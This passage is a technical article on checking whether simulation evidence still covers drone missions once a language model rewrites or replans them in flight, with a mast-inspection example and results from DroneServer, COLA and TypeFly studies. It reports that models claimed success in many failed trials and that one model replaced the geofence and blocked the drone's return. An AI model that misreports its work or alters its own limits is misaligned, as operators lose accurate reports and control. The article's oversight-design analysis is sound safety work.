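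If the obstacles don't move, the operator can compare where the two flights go and ignore when the drone reaches each point. The new flight stays outside the cylinder if every point on it is less than 7 m from *some* point on the old one. The reversed circle passes this test because both commanded paths trace the same circle, so tracking error of 2 m on each flight puts every point on the new flight within 4 m of the old one.

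This shortcut doesn't work for requirements that involve time, such as landing within 20 minutes. *Robust satisfaction of temporal logic over real-valued signals* (2010) presents measures of how far a flight is from breaking a requirement in time as well as in space. If the simulated flight landed after 17 minutes, it would have three minutes to spare, so a pause of a second or two would hardly matter.

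### Speed, turns and wind

The 2 m deviation comes from a simulated flight at one speed, around one circle, in still air. The new plan may be harder to follow. To fly a circle of radius R at speed v, a drone needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R. At 3 m/s, this is 0.6 m/s² on the 15 m circle and 1.1 m/s² on an 8 m circle. Doubling the speed on the 15 m circle raises it to 2.4 m/s². The drone may stray further if it has to turn harder or fly in a gusty wind.

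| The new flight strays by up to | Allowed change when comparing flights | Allowed reduction when starting from the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | less than 3 m | less than 7 m |
| 3 m | less than 2 m | less than 6 m |
| 5 m | none | less than 4 m |

In the last row, comparing the flights can't show that even the original plan is still safe, but starting from the radius shows that it is, with 4 m to spare.

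Even for the original plan in still air, the largest error in one flight may not be the largest possible. The operator can get a better estimate by repeatedly simulating combinations of the fastest speed, tightest turn and strongest wind they intend to allow, and using the largest error from all those flights. The limits on the new plan should then include that same speed, turn and wind.

### When one waypoint disappears

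The operator also has to compare each whole path, including the legs between waypoints. Suppose the model writes the circle as four waypoints, 15 m north, east, south and west of the mast. The drone flies straight between them, passing within 15 × cos 45° = 10.6 m of the axis. If it strays 2 m inward, it is still 2.6 m outside the cylinder, so even this rough circle passes.

Suppose a revised plan leaves out the east waypoint. The other three waypoints are the same as in the tested plan, but the drone now flies directly from north to south, on a path that runs through the mast.

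Software that compared only the waypoints shared by both plans would find no difference, but comparing the full paths would show a gap of 15 m, the distance between the missing waypoint and the new leg. Leaving one waypoint out of a circle of 36 would shift the path by only 0.2 m.

### Battery, triggers and photographs

A new plan can stay on the tested path and still fail a requirement that doesn't depend on the drone's position. Suppose each lap of the mast uses 12% of the battery, and the new plan adds a second lap. The drone then lands with 18% instead of 30%, below the 20% minimum. The operator has to estimate the extra energy separately and compare it with the 10-point battery margin.

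Evidence is harder to carry over when a step depends on a trigger. For example, a program might fly a second, closer circle with a radius of 8 m if an image detector gives the mast a rust score above 0.5. If the highest score in the simulated flight was 0.48, the drone flew only the 15 m circle. Moving the path 20 cm closer to the mast could raise the score to 0.51 and send the drone round the untested 8 m circle, about 7 m closer to the mast than the simulated flight.

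This doesn't contradict Fainekos and Pappas, because their result requires the flights to be close, not the plans. The operator can give the trigger its own margin, for example by relying on the comparison only if the simulated score stayed below 0.4. Justifying that limit requires some evidence of how much the score varies with the view. Alternatively, the operator can simulate both branches.

A change that is safe for the aircraft can still make the photographs too coarse. Suppose each pixel may cover at most 5 mm of the mast, and the camera achieves 4 mm from 15 m away. The width each pixel covers grows in proportion to distance, so the camera can be at most 18.75 m away. If the drone may stray 2 m from its path, the circle's radius can be at most 16.75 m. The keep-out cylinder also requires the radius to be above 8 m, so any radius above 8 m and up to 16.75 m meets both requirements.

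A drone could fly the tested circle perfectly with its camera facing away from the mast. A comparison meant to cover photographs therefore has to include the camera's heading and tilt as well as the drone's position.

### One mission in every permitted environment

So far, the plan has changed while the site has stayed the same. An operator may instead have a fixed plan but not know exactly where the obstacles will be. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues (2026) check one set of mission rules against every arrangement of obstacles within stated bounds.

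The simplified drone moves through a three-dimensional grid, one cell at a time, and each move uses the same amount of battery. It heads for its destination, but climbs if the next cell contains an obstacle and moves sideways if the next cell is in a no-fly zone. There can be up to four obstacles and four no-fly zones, and their exact positions and sizes are unknown but fall within set ranges.

A program called a solver then looks for values of these unknowns that would make the mission fail within a given number of steps. If it finds some, the operator gets a specific arrangement of obstacles and a flight that fails. If it proves there are none, the mission succeeds in every arrangement the model allows. Sampled simulations can't give that guarantee, however many are run, because each tests only one arrangement.

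In one example, on a grid with 100 cells along each side, the ranges kept two obstacles and two no-fly zones away from the route. The solver proved that no arrangement could make the mission fail within 30 steps. In another, the ranges allowed obstacles near the route, and the solver took 0.41 seconds to find a no-fly zone that blocked it. Even on the largest grid, with 125 cells along each side, the longest reported solving time was about 16 seconds. But these cases were fairly easy because Ul Ain and colleagues deliberately chose ranges either away from the route or close to it.

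The proof applies only to the model, which leaves out speed, continuous motion and moving obstacles. It also checks safety only at grid points, so a real drone moving diagonally between two of them could clip the corner of an obstacle. An operator could allow for this by enlarging the obstacles in the model. With 1 m cells, a drone flying straight between neighbouring grid points is never more than 0.87 m from the nearer one. If it also strays by up to 2 m, the total is 2.87 m, so enlarging every obstacle by 3 m in all directions would cover both.

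If the language model writes a new plan, the proof for the old one doesn't apply, and the operator has to run the solver again. This may be quicker than a full simulated flight, but it tests less because it doesn't run the autopilot software.

The same approach could treat part of the plan as unknown. For the mast, the operator could let the radius be anything from 12 to 20 m and look for a value that breaks a requirement. Checking the keep-out cylinder doesn't take a solver. The smallest circle is the worst case and leaves 4 m of clearance, so every circle in the range meets this requirement if the 2 m tracking limit holds for all of them. Other requirements need their own checks, and the photograph requirement rules out every radius above 16.75 m.

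### Measures of plan distance

Researchers in automated planning have another measure of how much a plan has changed, which they call stability. When a plan stops working partway through, software can write a new one from scratch or repair the old one. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, found that repair kept more of the original plan and could be faster. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) explains that Fox and colleagues took the word "stability" from control theory. A stable plan helps people who have already reviewed the original, because less of it is new to them.

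Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, describe Fox and colleagues' distance as the number of actions that appear in the old plan or the new one but not both. The table applies it to four changes at the mast, counting each waypoint as one action. The path gaps are calculated assuming that the drone adjusts its speed to keep pace with the old plan.

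| Change | Plan distance | Largest gap between paths at any moment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly the 36 waypoints in reverse order | 0 | 30 m | Safe |
| Delete one of the 36 waypoints | 1 | 0.2 m | Safe |
| Delete the east waypoint from the four-waypoint circle | 1 | 15 m | Hits the mast |
| Shrink the 36-waypoint circle from 15 m to 14 m | 72 | 1 m | Safe |

The fatal change, deleting the east waypoint, has a plan distance of only 1, while the harmless 1 m reduction has a distance of 72 because it replaces every waypoint. Moving the east waypoint by a metre would count as 2, for one missing action and one new one, so this measure treats it as a bigger change than the deletion. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* presents a method that always finds the repaired plan with the smallest distance. The method accepts only plans that solve the planning problem, so it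 would reject the deletion if the problem included the mast, but the distance alone would not show that the deletion is unsafe.

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, note that the measure treats "A, then B" and "B, then A" as identical. But a drone that flies north and then climbs might hit a building that it would have cleared by climbing first. Their own measure accounts for the order of the actions and the expected final state. It gives the two orders a plan difference of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it still doesn't include the path between actions.

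The measure can also exaggerate how much two plans differ. Coman and Muñoz-Avila warn that an expert may consider two plans very similar even if they have few actions in common. *Measuring Plan Diversity* adds that earlier measures can give inconsistent results for the same plans.

Counting changes in the text is even less reliable. In a stored MAVLink latitude such as 511234568, a one-character edit moves the waypoint about a centimetre if it changes the last digit by one, but about 1,100 km if it changes the first digit by one. In a generated program, renaming every variable could alter half the lines without affecting the flight.

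### Checking the new plan directly

An operator can also check the new plan without comparing it with the old one. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a way to do this for missions that farm robots fly or drive. One language model writes the mission, and another independently turns the same request into a formal specification of the tasks and their order. A third model, from a different provider, checks whether sample task sequences that satisfy the specification match the request. Conventional software then checks every possible run of the mission against the specification and reports any violation so the first model can try again.

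The specifications use a limited form of temporal logic that leaves out "always", so they can require a robot to go to a tree and then measure its temperature, but not to stay 6 m away from something throughout the mission. At the mast, a check like this could catch a missing return leg but not a circle that is too small. The operator would still need the distance calculation or a new simulated flight to catch that.

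## What changes when the model replans in flight

Before takeoff, an operator can compare two complete plans, but a plan written in flight starts from the drone's current position with part of the battery already used. Suppose the drone is on the far side of the mast when the operator asks for another lap, and the model writes a new circle that starts on the near side. The new circle may match the tested one exactly, but the direct route to its starting point runs through the mast.

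### Grades of change

An in-flight change can make the simulated flight slightly less useful or almost useless. The table lists the changes from least to most disruptive.

| Change in flight | Example at the mast | What the earlier simulation still supports |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot failsafe | The battery runs low and the drone returns to the launch point | The flight up to that moment, and the return too if the operator simulated it from that part of the circle |
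| Branch already in the plan | A detector reports rust and the drone flies a second circle that the plan contains | Everything, if both branches flew in the simulator |
| Changed parameter | The radius goes from 15 m to 14 m | The requirements whose margins cover the change |
| Reordered or added waypoints | The model adds a stop above the neighbouring roof | The legs that stay the same, but not the new ones |
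| New goal | The operator asks for photographs of a different building | General facts about the aircraft, such as how far it strays and how much battery it uses per minute |
| Full live control | The model chooses each move after seeing the result of the last | No particular path, only a success rate over many simulated missions |

The changes in the table differ in how much the operator knows beforehand, and one near the top can still be dangerous. For example, a failsafe that flies the drone straight home from the far side hits the mast, while a new goal over an empty field may be harmless.

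The same request can also fall under different grades in different systems. If the operator asks to go a little closer, one system may change only the radius. Another may discard the rest of the plan and have the model write a new one, which could also change the height, speed and direction. Far more of the evidence from simulation still applies in the first system.

### From observation to new commands

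An early example of in-flight replanning is TypeFly, the system with its own compact drone language. A replan there can start in three ways. The model can write the word "replan" into its own plan, a user's rule can trigger one after a large movement, such as more than 10 m forward, or the software can trigger one after a syntax error or a mechanical fault. The process then runs as follows, as Chen, Ling and colleagues explain in *TypeFly* (2023):

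1. The drone stops carrying out the old plan.
2. Object-detection software turns the current camera image into a text list of objects and their positions.
3. The system sends the model a prompt with this list, the task, the available commands, some examples and the previous plan. The model has to work out from these how much of the task is already done.
4. The model writes a new plan, and the drone starts on it.

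For the task "Turn around and go to the apple", the model can write a half turn followed by "replan". After the turn, the camera may show a chair in the way, so the next plan moves the drone to the left before going to the apple. A test of the original plan before takeoff covers only the half turn, because the model hasn't yet written the part that avoids the chair.

TypeFly also runs each statement as soon as the model writes it, without waiting for the rest of the plan. This kept the wait for a first movement below 1.5 seconds on all the test tasks, but it means nobody can simulate the whole plan before the drone starts moving.

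A more recent system, COLA, lets an operator redirect several aircraft in ordinary language. *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, 2026) gives the example of an operator who calls one drone home and passes its waypoints 25 to 28 to another. The software fills a prompt with the current state of the vehicles, the conversation so far, the mission, the available functions and the rules. GPT-4o then outputs two function calls, one to send the first drone home and one to transfer its waypoints. Those waypoints come from the original mission, but the second drone now has to fly between them and its own route, and no earlier simulation of the original allocation included that leg.

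Other systems have no complete plan to revise. In *AerialClaw* (2026), the model selects one skill, observes the result, then selects the next. Herron, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Agentic Framework for Autonomous Drone-Based Visual Inspection*, add a separate step after every action in which the model evaluates the result, decides whether to stop, and writes notes for the next step. They found that this more elaborate loop wasn't always better, and that its value depended on the model and the difficulty of the task.

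### The DroneServer trials

The largest set of measurements here comes from Ramos Silva and Burke, whose DroneServer lets any tool-calling model command an ArduPilot or PX4 aircraft. Its 98 tools cover tasks such as taking off, flying to a point and reading the battery, and it checks each of the model's requests before carrying it out.

The trials used ten standard missions. In one, the drone had to fly a square with 60 m sides, and in another it had to fly 60 m north, return and land. The model received one request in plain English and no further instructions from the test software. The main experiment ran 11 model configurations through eight of the missions in simulation, five times on each of the two autopilots. Smaller sets of trials, including 27 on real aircraft, brought the total to 1,037 scored trials.

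The researchers scored the trials from telemetry and server logs and ignored the model's own reports of its actions. By their main rule, which counts refusing a deliberately dangerous order as a pass, 914 trials passed and 123 failed. Success rates on the six ordinary missions ranged from 76% to 100% across models on ArduPilot and from 60% to 100% on PX4. A fixed script with no language model passed all eight missions it could run.

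These rates may be slightly generous because the researchers changed four scoring or test settings after some of the flights, and every change made passing easier. The change they quantify most fully is to how close a drone must get to count as having arrived. Keeping the original distance would have added only three failures.

### Ten seconds without a clock

One mission was the hover for "about ten seconds", where typical times varied widely between models. The table covers all 110 simulated trials.

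| Hold time in simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Shortest and longest | 1.1 s and 26.7 s |
| Median | 8.3 s |
| Middle half of the trials | 3.4 to 12.8 s |
| Within 2 s of the request | 26 of 110 trials |

The models had no clock and no tool for waiting. Time passed only while a model was composing its next request or the server was answering, so a hold lasted roughly the number of requests multiplied by the time each took. In nine trials, the model announced a ten-second wait in the same message as the command that ended it.

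Telling a model to keep checking the telemetry until the time was up didn't make its hold times accurate. In four real flights with the ordinary ten-second request, the aircraft held for 2.6 to 5.1 seconds. In five others, the model was told to keep checking, and the aircraft held for 1.5 to 8.3 times as long as requested. The longest hold was 41.3 seconds.

This also limits what a simulated hold can predict. Reading the position took about 0.13 seconds on the real ArduPilot aircraft and 1.13 seconds on the PX4 one, so the same model completed a check about every 1.0 seconds on the first and every 2.2 seconds on the second. At those rates, five checks would take about 5 and 11 seconds. If the simulator returns the position faster than the aircraft does, the same decisions can produce different flights.

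At the mast, an operator might ask the drone to wait ten seconds for a crane's arm to swing past. If it held for only 1.1 seconds, it could fly into the arm. Letting ordinary software count the time would fix this. In a few simulated trials, models happened to use a tool that waits up to ten seconds for a message from the autopilot, and five of the six waits were within 0.01 seconds of ten seconds. Ramos Silva and Burke plan to add a proper waiting tool.

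### When the autopilot holds the plan

DroneServer also has a mode that stores the full list of waypoints on the autopilot. The server tracks the drone's progress and applies fixed rules, such as sending the drone home when the battery falls to 25%. A model can start, monitor, pause or abort the mission, but in these tests no model revised the waypoints during a flight.

In the longest demonstration, a simulated drone flew a 37.8-minute survey with about 4.8 km of legs. Partway through, the researchers removed the client, the program that had been sending commands to the server, for four minutes. The drone continued and completed all 19 mission items. A shorter repeat with more complete recording gave the same result, and the drone reached four mission items while no client was connected. A script started both flights, with no language model involved.

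When language models supervised the same class of mission, three of nine trials passed. Each model had only one trial, so the results provide little evidence about any particular model, and one of the three passes depended on a limit that the researchers had raised after earlier flights. The results are also not directly comparable with the 37.8-minute flight, which followed a different route and used a script instead of a model.

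The survey shows that a drone with a stored plan can finish it without the model. If the model is choosing each leg and the connection fails, the drone has no plan left to finish and has to fall back on a failsafe. An operator who wants the evidence from a simulated flight to still apply to the real one therefore has a reason to store the plan on the autopilot, even if a model may later change it.

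### Commands sent too early

The largest group of failures, 20 trials, came from sending the next command before the drone had reached its destination. The task was to fly 60 m north and then return. The tool reported success after the outward command, but this meant only that the autopilot had accepted the command. Models then sent the drone home too early, and in all 20 trials they told the operator that the mission had succeeded.

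The same mistake would be worse at the mast. If a model sent the points of the circle one after another without waiting for the drone to reach each one, the drone would turn towards each new target as soon as it received it. A target only a third of the way round the circle could bring the drone inside the keep-out cylinder if it strayed by 2 m, and a target halfway round would send it into the mast.

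In another 16 failures, the server accepted a stored mission but didn't fly all of it. In 10 of these, the model repeated the server's false report of completion. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute two of the three largest groups of failures substantially to their own software. They include the confusing success message behind the 20 early commands, although the description of the tool that returned it told models to check for arrival.

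Models reported success in 62 of the 123 failed trials, and in 30 of those the false statement came from the server. The models also missed evidence available to them. One reported that the mission was complete in the same message that gave a position 1,209 m from the launch point. When the researchers corrected the server and repeated the affected trials, some failures disappeared, but others remained, including PX4 flights in which the drone climbed but never left the launch point.

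A model that replans in flight can reason correctly from a false report and still write a bad plan. If the server reports that the drone has finished circling a mast when it is only halfway round, a command to fly straight to the next task may send the drone into the mast.

The study reports how often models recovered from an error they could see, but not an error rate per replan. Among ordinary missions with at least one rejected or failed command, 46 of 67 still succeeded on ArduPilot and 39 of 74 on PX4. Four models recovered every time on ArduPilot, while neither version of Grok 4.20 ever did.

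### What to simulate when the path isn't known

Before a flight with replanning, the operator can use the simulator to test how the model, prompt, tools and autopilot together respond to unplanned events. The operator writes a set of these events, such as a crane appearing a quarter of the way round the circle, a request for a closer look, or a failed command. The simulation runs many times with the events at different moments, and ordinary code checks each flight against the requirements.

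This gives a success rate for missions of that kind. It can't test the path the drone will fly, because that path depends on observations and model outputs that don't exist yet. Even a large number of passes provides little evidence about rare events. If only ten of 299 successful missions included a replan, those ten are the operator's only evidence about replanning, and they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

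In one real DroneServer mission, the model had to roll an imaginary die, choose north, east, south or west from the result, fly 1 m that way and land. Models from five providers each completed this on two aircraft, although the ten successes took 20 attempts. A simulated run that went north wouldn't have tested a real flight that went south. The operator could test all four directions beforehand, so that the model would be choosing between tested branches in flight. That isn't possible for a search in which the model can choose any point on the map.

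The simulated setup also has to match the real one in ways that matter little for a stored plan:

- **Autopilot.** GPT-5.2 passed 97.4% of its core trials on ArduPilot but 82.5% on PX4, so results from one may not apply to the other.
- **Prompt.** The wording should stay the same, since a model may act differently when told that the aircraft is real.
- **Speed of time.** If the simulator runs ten times faster than real time, a model that takes 3 seconds to answer appears to take 30. If the simulator pauses while the model thinks, the delay disappears altogether.
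- **Sequence of events.** The test should include every handover and interruption expected on the day.

In COLA's simulations, the drones took off by themselves, but in the live tests human pilots launched them and handed over control in the air. On two of the four flights, the supervising model rejected the handover because it assessed the safety conditions as unmet. Inconsistent altitude readings may have caused this. Ludwig and colleagues report several behaviours that their extensive simulations hadn't produced. These rejections may be among them, because the simulated missions began with a different sequence of steps.

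### How small risks add up

Every replan is another opportunity for the model to write a bad plan. If each replan has probability p of being bad, independently of the others, the probability of at least one bad plan in k replans is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 1% chance each time, ten replans give 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. The 1% is only for illustration.

| Chance that one replan is bad | At least one bad plan in 10 replans | In 50 replans |
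|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

To keep the total chance of failure across ten replans near 1%, the operator needs a failure rate of about 0.1% per replan. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes nearly 3,000 independent replans without a failure.

Replans in the same flight are rarely independent, because they share a model, a prompt and a set of sensors. Suppose the model misreads the height reference in 1% of flights and repeats the mistake in every replan. The chance that a flight has at least one bad plan is then 1%, because all the bad plans fall in the same few flights. But replanning won't correct the error in those flights, whereas it might correct an independent error.

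Earlier replans can also make later ones harder. Each adds text to the conversation, and may leave the drone with less battery or in a more awkward position. If the chance of a bad plan starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each replan, the total after ten is 43%. The general formula is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₖ),

where hᵢ is the probability that replan i is bad when all the earlier ones were good.

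Several changes that are each reasonable can together use up a safety margin. Suppose the model moves the mast circle inward by 1.5 m five times, and the software compares each plan only with the previous one. Each change is small, but the radius falls from 15 m to 7.5 m. If the drone then strays 2 m inward, it comes within 5.5 m of the axis, inside the 6 m keep-out cylinder. The software should compare each new circle with the cylinder or with the original tested plan.

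Repeated detours can also drain the battery below its minimum. The simulated mission landed with 30% charge. If each detour uses 3 percentage points, three detours leave 21%, but a fourth leaves 18%, below the 20% minimum.

### Flying while the model thinks

A model plans from a snapshot, and the drone and its surroundings may have moved by the time the model answers. The table uses typical decision times from the simulated DroneServer trials and assumes the drone continues at 3 m/s.

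| How the software reached the model | Median time per decision, by model | Distance flown meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Directly through the provider | 0.6 to 3.1 s | 2 to 9 m |
| Through a broker | 1.4 to 22.2 s | 4 to 67 m |
| On a laptop | 14.5 to 35.3 s | 44 to 106 m |

One lap of the mast is 94 m, so the drone would finish a lap before the slowest laptop model made one decision. A replan that needs several tool calls takes several times as long as a single decision.

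Much of the delay can come from the time the model takes to write its answer. When Chen and colleagues measured GPT-4 in March 2024, each token of output took about as long as 2,800 tokens of input. Newer models have different speeds, but this difference between input and output explains why TypeFly uses long prompts and very short plans. It is also a reason to have the model change one number in a stored mission instead of writing a new program.

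In Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, models waited long enough in all five flights with a minimum time but missed the tight deadline in both flights that had one. Deciding and acting took at least about 1.9 seconds on the ArduPilot aircraft and 4.6 seconds on the PX4 one. In one attempt, a slow reasoning model sent the right command 0.67 seconds too late, after an overheating drone had settled on the ground.

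A quadcopter can hover while it waits for the model's answer, but hovering uses battery, and things around it can keep moving. A person walking at normal speed covers about 4 m in three seconds. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation*, Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026) tried two other remedies in simulation. The drone slowed down while a model examined its camera image, and if it passed the correct turning before the answer came, it flew back to where it had taken the picture. Conventional software kept the drone stable throughout.

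With these measures, the slowest model was also the most successful. It took 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 0.7 seconds for the fastest, which rarely produced an answer in the required format. Sodre and colleagues conclude that delay wasn't the main obstacle in their setup. However, their missions took place in a fixed indoor arena. A drone can fly back to where it took a picture, but a person or vehicle in the picture may have moved by then.

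Running a model on the drone avoids the network delay, but a small aircraft can carry only so much computing power. The survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) describes onboard models as less reliable with complex instructions. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a study of military drones by the AI governance institute GovAI, finds that large general-purpose models are too slow for many fast-paced tasks, while small ones can't handle many of the complex decisions.

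### Whether to replan at all

The best reason to replan is that the simulation results may no longer apply. If a crane swings across the circle after takeoff, the simulated flight with 7 m of clearance no longer matches the site. Continuing with the tested plan then means flying it in conditions that were never tested, and a new plan that accounts for the crane could well be safer.

Some missions also depend on replanning. A drone searching for a missing hiker has to react to what it sees, and nobody can list every useful reaction in advance. Instructions can change during a flight too. On COLA's fourth live flight, the operator unexpectedly asked for one aircraft to return early and another to take over its waypoints, and the system did so. Without replanning, the operator would have had to leave part of the search undone or arrange another flight, which would have added takeoff and landing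 risks.

Sodre and colleagues directly compared fixed software with models in a simulated arena, where drones followed lines and read navigation codes at the intersections. When the researchers damaged half of the codes, the fixed software completed none of its missions, while the best model completed 78.6%. There were few trials, but the fixed software had no way to continue without a readable code.

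The same experiment also shows that a model can disrupt a mission that was going well, as well as rescue a failing one. With undamaged codes, the fixed software and the best model succeeded in every trial, but the other two models succeeded in 80% and 0% of trials.

The model may replan in flight because of a false observation. On one real DroneServer aircraft, a warm pressure sensor cooled during takeoff and registered a climb that wasn't happening. The autopilot corrected for it by descending, while the altitude reading stayed steady. A model that replanned from that reading would have overestimated the drone's altitude. The same sensor fault would affect the tested plan, but a model that replanned might also choose a lower route because of the wrong altitude.

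A language model may not be the right tool for every change. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* warns that these models don't represent wind, energy use or flight dynamics precisely enough for drone operation. The planner in *Adaptive Long-range UAV Flight Planning using Monte Carlo Search Trees* (2026) accounts for all three and can compute a new route when a no-fly zone appears. An operator could leave such detours to a conventional planner and use the language model to interpret new requests.

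Whether to fly a new plan with less testing depends largely on what happens if the drone stops instead. At the mast, it can usually hover, return along a route the operator has already simulated, and wait on the ground while the model writes a new plan and the simulator tests it. This may require a battery change and some time. In the search for the missing hiker, returning after the first unexpected sighting could defeat the purpose of the flight, so it may be worth accepting a plan with less evidence behind it.

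## Limiting what in-flight replanning may change

If the drone can't return each time its plan has to change, the operator can restrict the model before the flight so that any change in the air either stays within what the simulations covered or has to pass a new check. Operators usually start with an *envelope*, which is a set of stated limits on the drone's location, speed, flight time, battery use and actions.

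| Method | Evidence that still applies after a change | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limits on space, speed, time and energy | Worst-case arguments that cover any plan inside the limits | The wrong task, flown inside the limits |
| Edit rules for individual fields | Simulations of the same sequence of actions across the permitted values | A permitted value that doesn't suit the task |
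| Choice among tested branches | The simulated flight of the chosen branch | A wrong choice, or a situation that no branch fits |
| Check or simulation before adoption | Little about the old path, but there is new evidence about the new one | Obstacles missing from the map, and changes during the check |
| Monitor with a trusted fallback | The simulated flights of the fallback | Dangers that the monitor can't measure |
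| Approval by a person or traffic service | Whatever the approver reviews | Errors that the approver can't see |

### Limits enforced outside the model

A limit written into the prompt works only if the model follows it. An enforced limit belongs in ordinary software that checks every command and that the model can't edit. This software can run on the server, the companion computer or the autopilot.

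The software also has to act early enough to stop the drone inside the geofence, which may not be possible without a speed limit. A drone flying at speed v covers v × t metres during a delay of t seconds, then needs v²/(2a) metres to stop with a deceleration of a. At 3 m/s, with a one-second delay and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², it needs 3 + 3 = 6 m. If the mast mission's 60 m geofence is centred on the mast, the software should therefore intervene 54 m from the mast. At 6 m/s the drone needs 18 m, so the software has to intervene at 42 m.

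By the same calculation, to keep the drone out of the 6 m cylinder at the mast, the software should intervene when the drone comes within 12 m of the axis. The tested flight came no closer than 13 m, so it would not have triggered the rule, but the margin was only 1 m.

A battery limit should depend on how far the drone is from home. On stored missions, the server built by Ramos Silva and Burke orders a return at 25% charge and a landing at 10%. A return that uses 3 percentage points leaves the drone with 22% at landing, above the mast mission's 20% minimum, but one that uses 8 points leaves it with 17%. A safer rule sets the return threshold at 20% plus the charge needed to fly home from the current position.

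### DroneServer's geofence trials

Ramos Silva and Burke treat the language model as an untrusted commander. Their server passes each request through a fixed sequence of checks, including the client's permissions, how dangerous the command is, the altitude and speed limits, the geofence and the state of the aircraft. If the checking software itself fails, the server blocks the command. The checks added a median of 0.12 milliseconds per call, which is too short a delay to justify leaving them out.

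The server has its own geofence because an operator may have switched off the autopilot's. It compares individual targets with this fence, and whole missions before upload. To test it, the researchers asked each model in their main simulated experiment to fly to a point 50 km north. No aircraft left the permitted zone in any of the 110 trials:

| What prevented the flight | Trials |
|---|---|
| The model refused in its reply and never sent the command | 48 |
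| The model sent the command and the server blocked it | 62 |

The evidence about the server comes from the 62 blocked commands. A model's refusal is welcome but unreliable, since models chose to attempt the flight in more than half of the trials.

However, a target 50 km away is easy to recognise, and 62 versions of one request provide little evidence about a target just beyond the fence. Other tests add a little more. In one real flight, the server rejected a target 30 m outside the fence, and the aircraft held its position and landed normally. In a simulated mission to the nearest hospital, the server refused every out-of-bounds coordinate from an online map service. It also gave the required response in all 29 cases of a test suite that imitated a hostile or confused model, but Ramos Silva and Burke wrote both the server and the suite, and they acknowledge that no outside team has tried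 to break the server.

The fence is also two-dimensional, so height needs a separate limit. If the fence is round, the software only has to check both ends of a straight leg, because the line between two points in a circle stays inside the circle. If the fence is L-shaped, part of a leg can lie outside it even when both ends are inside, so the software has to check the whole leg.

Finally, the model must not control the geofence. In one simulated hospital mission, GLM-4.7-Flash flew the drone to the hospital, then uploaded and switched on a new geofence around the hospital. The system then rejected every command that would have brought the drone home.

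### Edit rules

Edit rules specify which values in the tested plan the model may change in flight, and by how much. The model returns only the new values, such as "radius: 16 m", and ordinary software builds the waypoints.

For the mast mission, the rules might be:

| Field | Permitted values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 14.5 to 16.5 m | A smaller circle could trigger the 12 m rule, and a larger one could make the photographs too coarse |
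| Height above takeoff point | 28 to 35 m | At 28 m, the drone still clears the roof by 6 m after straying 2 m |
| Speed | 1.5 to 3 m/s | The simulations covered these speeds |
| Number of laps | 1 | A second lap would use too much battery |
| Camera direction | Towards the mast | The mission needs photographs of the mast |
| Order of waypoints, geofence, failsafes | No change | A change could invalidate the tested return |

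The distance calculation would allow any radius above 8 m, but the lower limit is set higher because a monitor that measures only distance would keep interrupting flights on the smaller circles. A monitor that also measured the drone's speed towards the mast could permit smaller circles, but there would be more software to test.

The operator should test the permitted values in combination. Three adjustable numbers give 2³ = 8 combinations of lowest and highest values, so eight simulated flights are a good start. But the worst case may lie between these extremes, as when the drone shakes most at a medium speed. The operator should therefore simulate some intermediate values too, or use an argument that covers the whole range, like the distance calculation.

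The software has to compare each revised plan with the tested plan rather than with the previous revision. It should also limit how often the model may change the plan, because a drone that keeps switching between two acceptable circles may never finish either.

### Branches tested before takeoff

With tested branches, the model chooses among options that the operator has already simulated and that are stored on the autopilot or companion computer. At the mast, the options might be to fly the normal circle, fly a wider circle, hover or return.

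A mission with five decision points and three options at each has 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences. The operator can avoid simulating them all by making every branch start and end in a hover at the same point. If the three options are also the same each time, simulating three branches covers every path.

The simulations don't cover everything that changes from one branch to the next. The battery is lower at the start of each new branch, so software has to add up the energy the branches use and refuse any branch that would leave too little for the return. The simulations should also include the lowest charge at which each branch may start.

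Simulation tests each branch only from its starting point. If the model chooses a branch while the drone is on the far side of the mast, the drone should first follow the arc to the shared hover point rather than fly straight there.

This method suits events that the operator can predict, such as finding rust or losing a camera, better than an open-ended search.

### Checking a change before adopting it

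If no branch fits, the model can propose a new plan while the old one stays in control:

1. Software records the drone's position, battery level and current plan.
2. The model writes the proposed change.
3. Software builds the whole remaining flight, including the leg from the drone's expected position and the return home.
4. Ordinary code checks the distances, speed, battery and permitted actions.
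5. If the path is new, a simulator flies it.
6. If the plan passes, software confirms that the drone's current state still matches the one used in the check, then switches plans.

The check needs a deadline because the drone keeps moving while the simulation runs. Suppose the new part of the flight takes 31 seconds, about one lap of the mast, and the simulator runs ten times faster than real time. The simulation then takes about 3 seconds, and a drone flying at 3 m/s travels about 9 m in that time. To allow for this, the software can start the new path from a point further ahead, or the drone can stop and wait.

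Waiting also uses battery. If hovering uses 4 percentage points a minute, the mast mission's 10 spare points allow at most two and a half minutes of waiting, and less if the new plan uses more energy. When time runs out, the proposal expires. The drone continues with the old plan if that is still safe, and otherwise flies a tested return.

A passing check provides evidence about the new plan, but usually from only one quick simulated flight, while the original plan may have been tested in many, with different winds and battery levels. It therefore makes sense to require a larger margin from the new plan, for example staying at least 5 m from the cylinder when the original only had to stay outside it.

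### A probability map as a check on search plans

A search plan can pass distance and battery checks and still not be sensible. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Bernal Russell and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for drones looking for missing people. When a drone photographs a possible clue, such as a hat, a chain of model calls describes it, assesses whether it belongs to the missing person and proposes areas to search.

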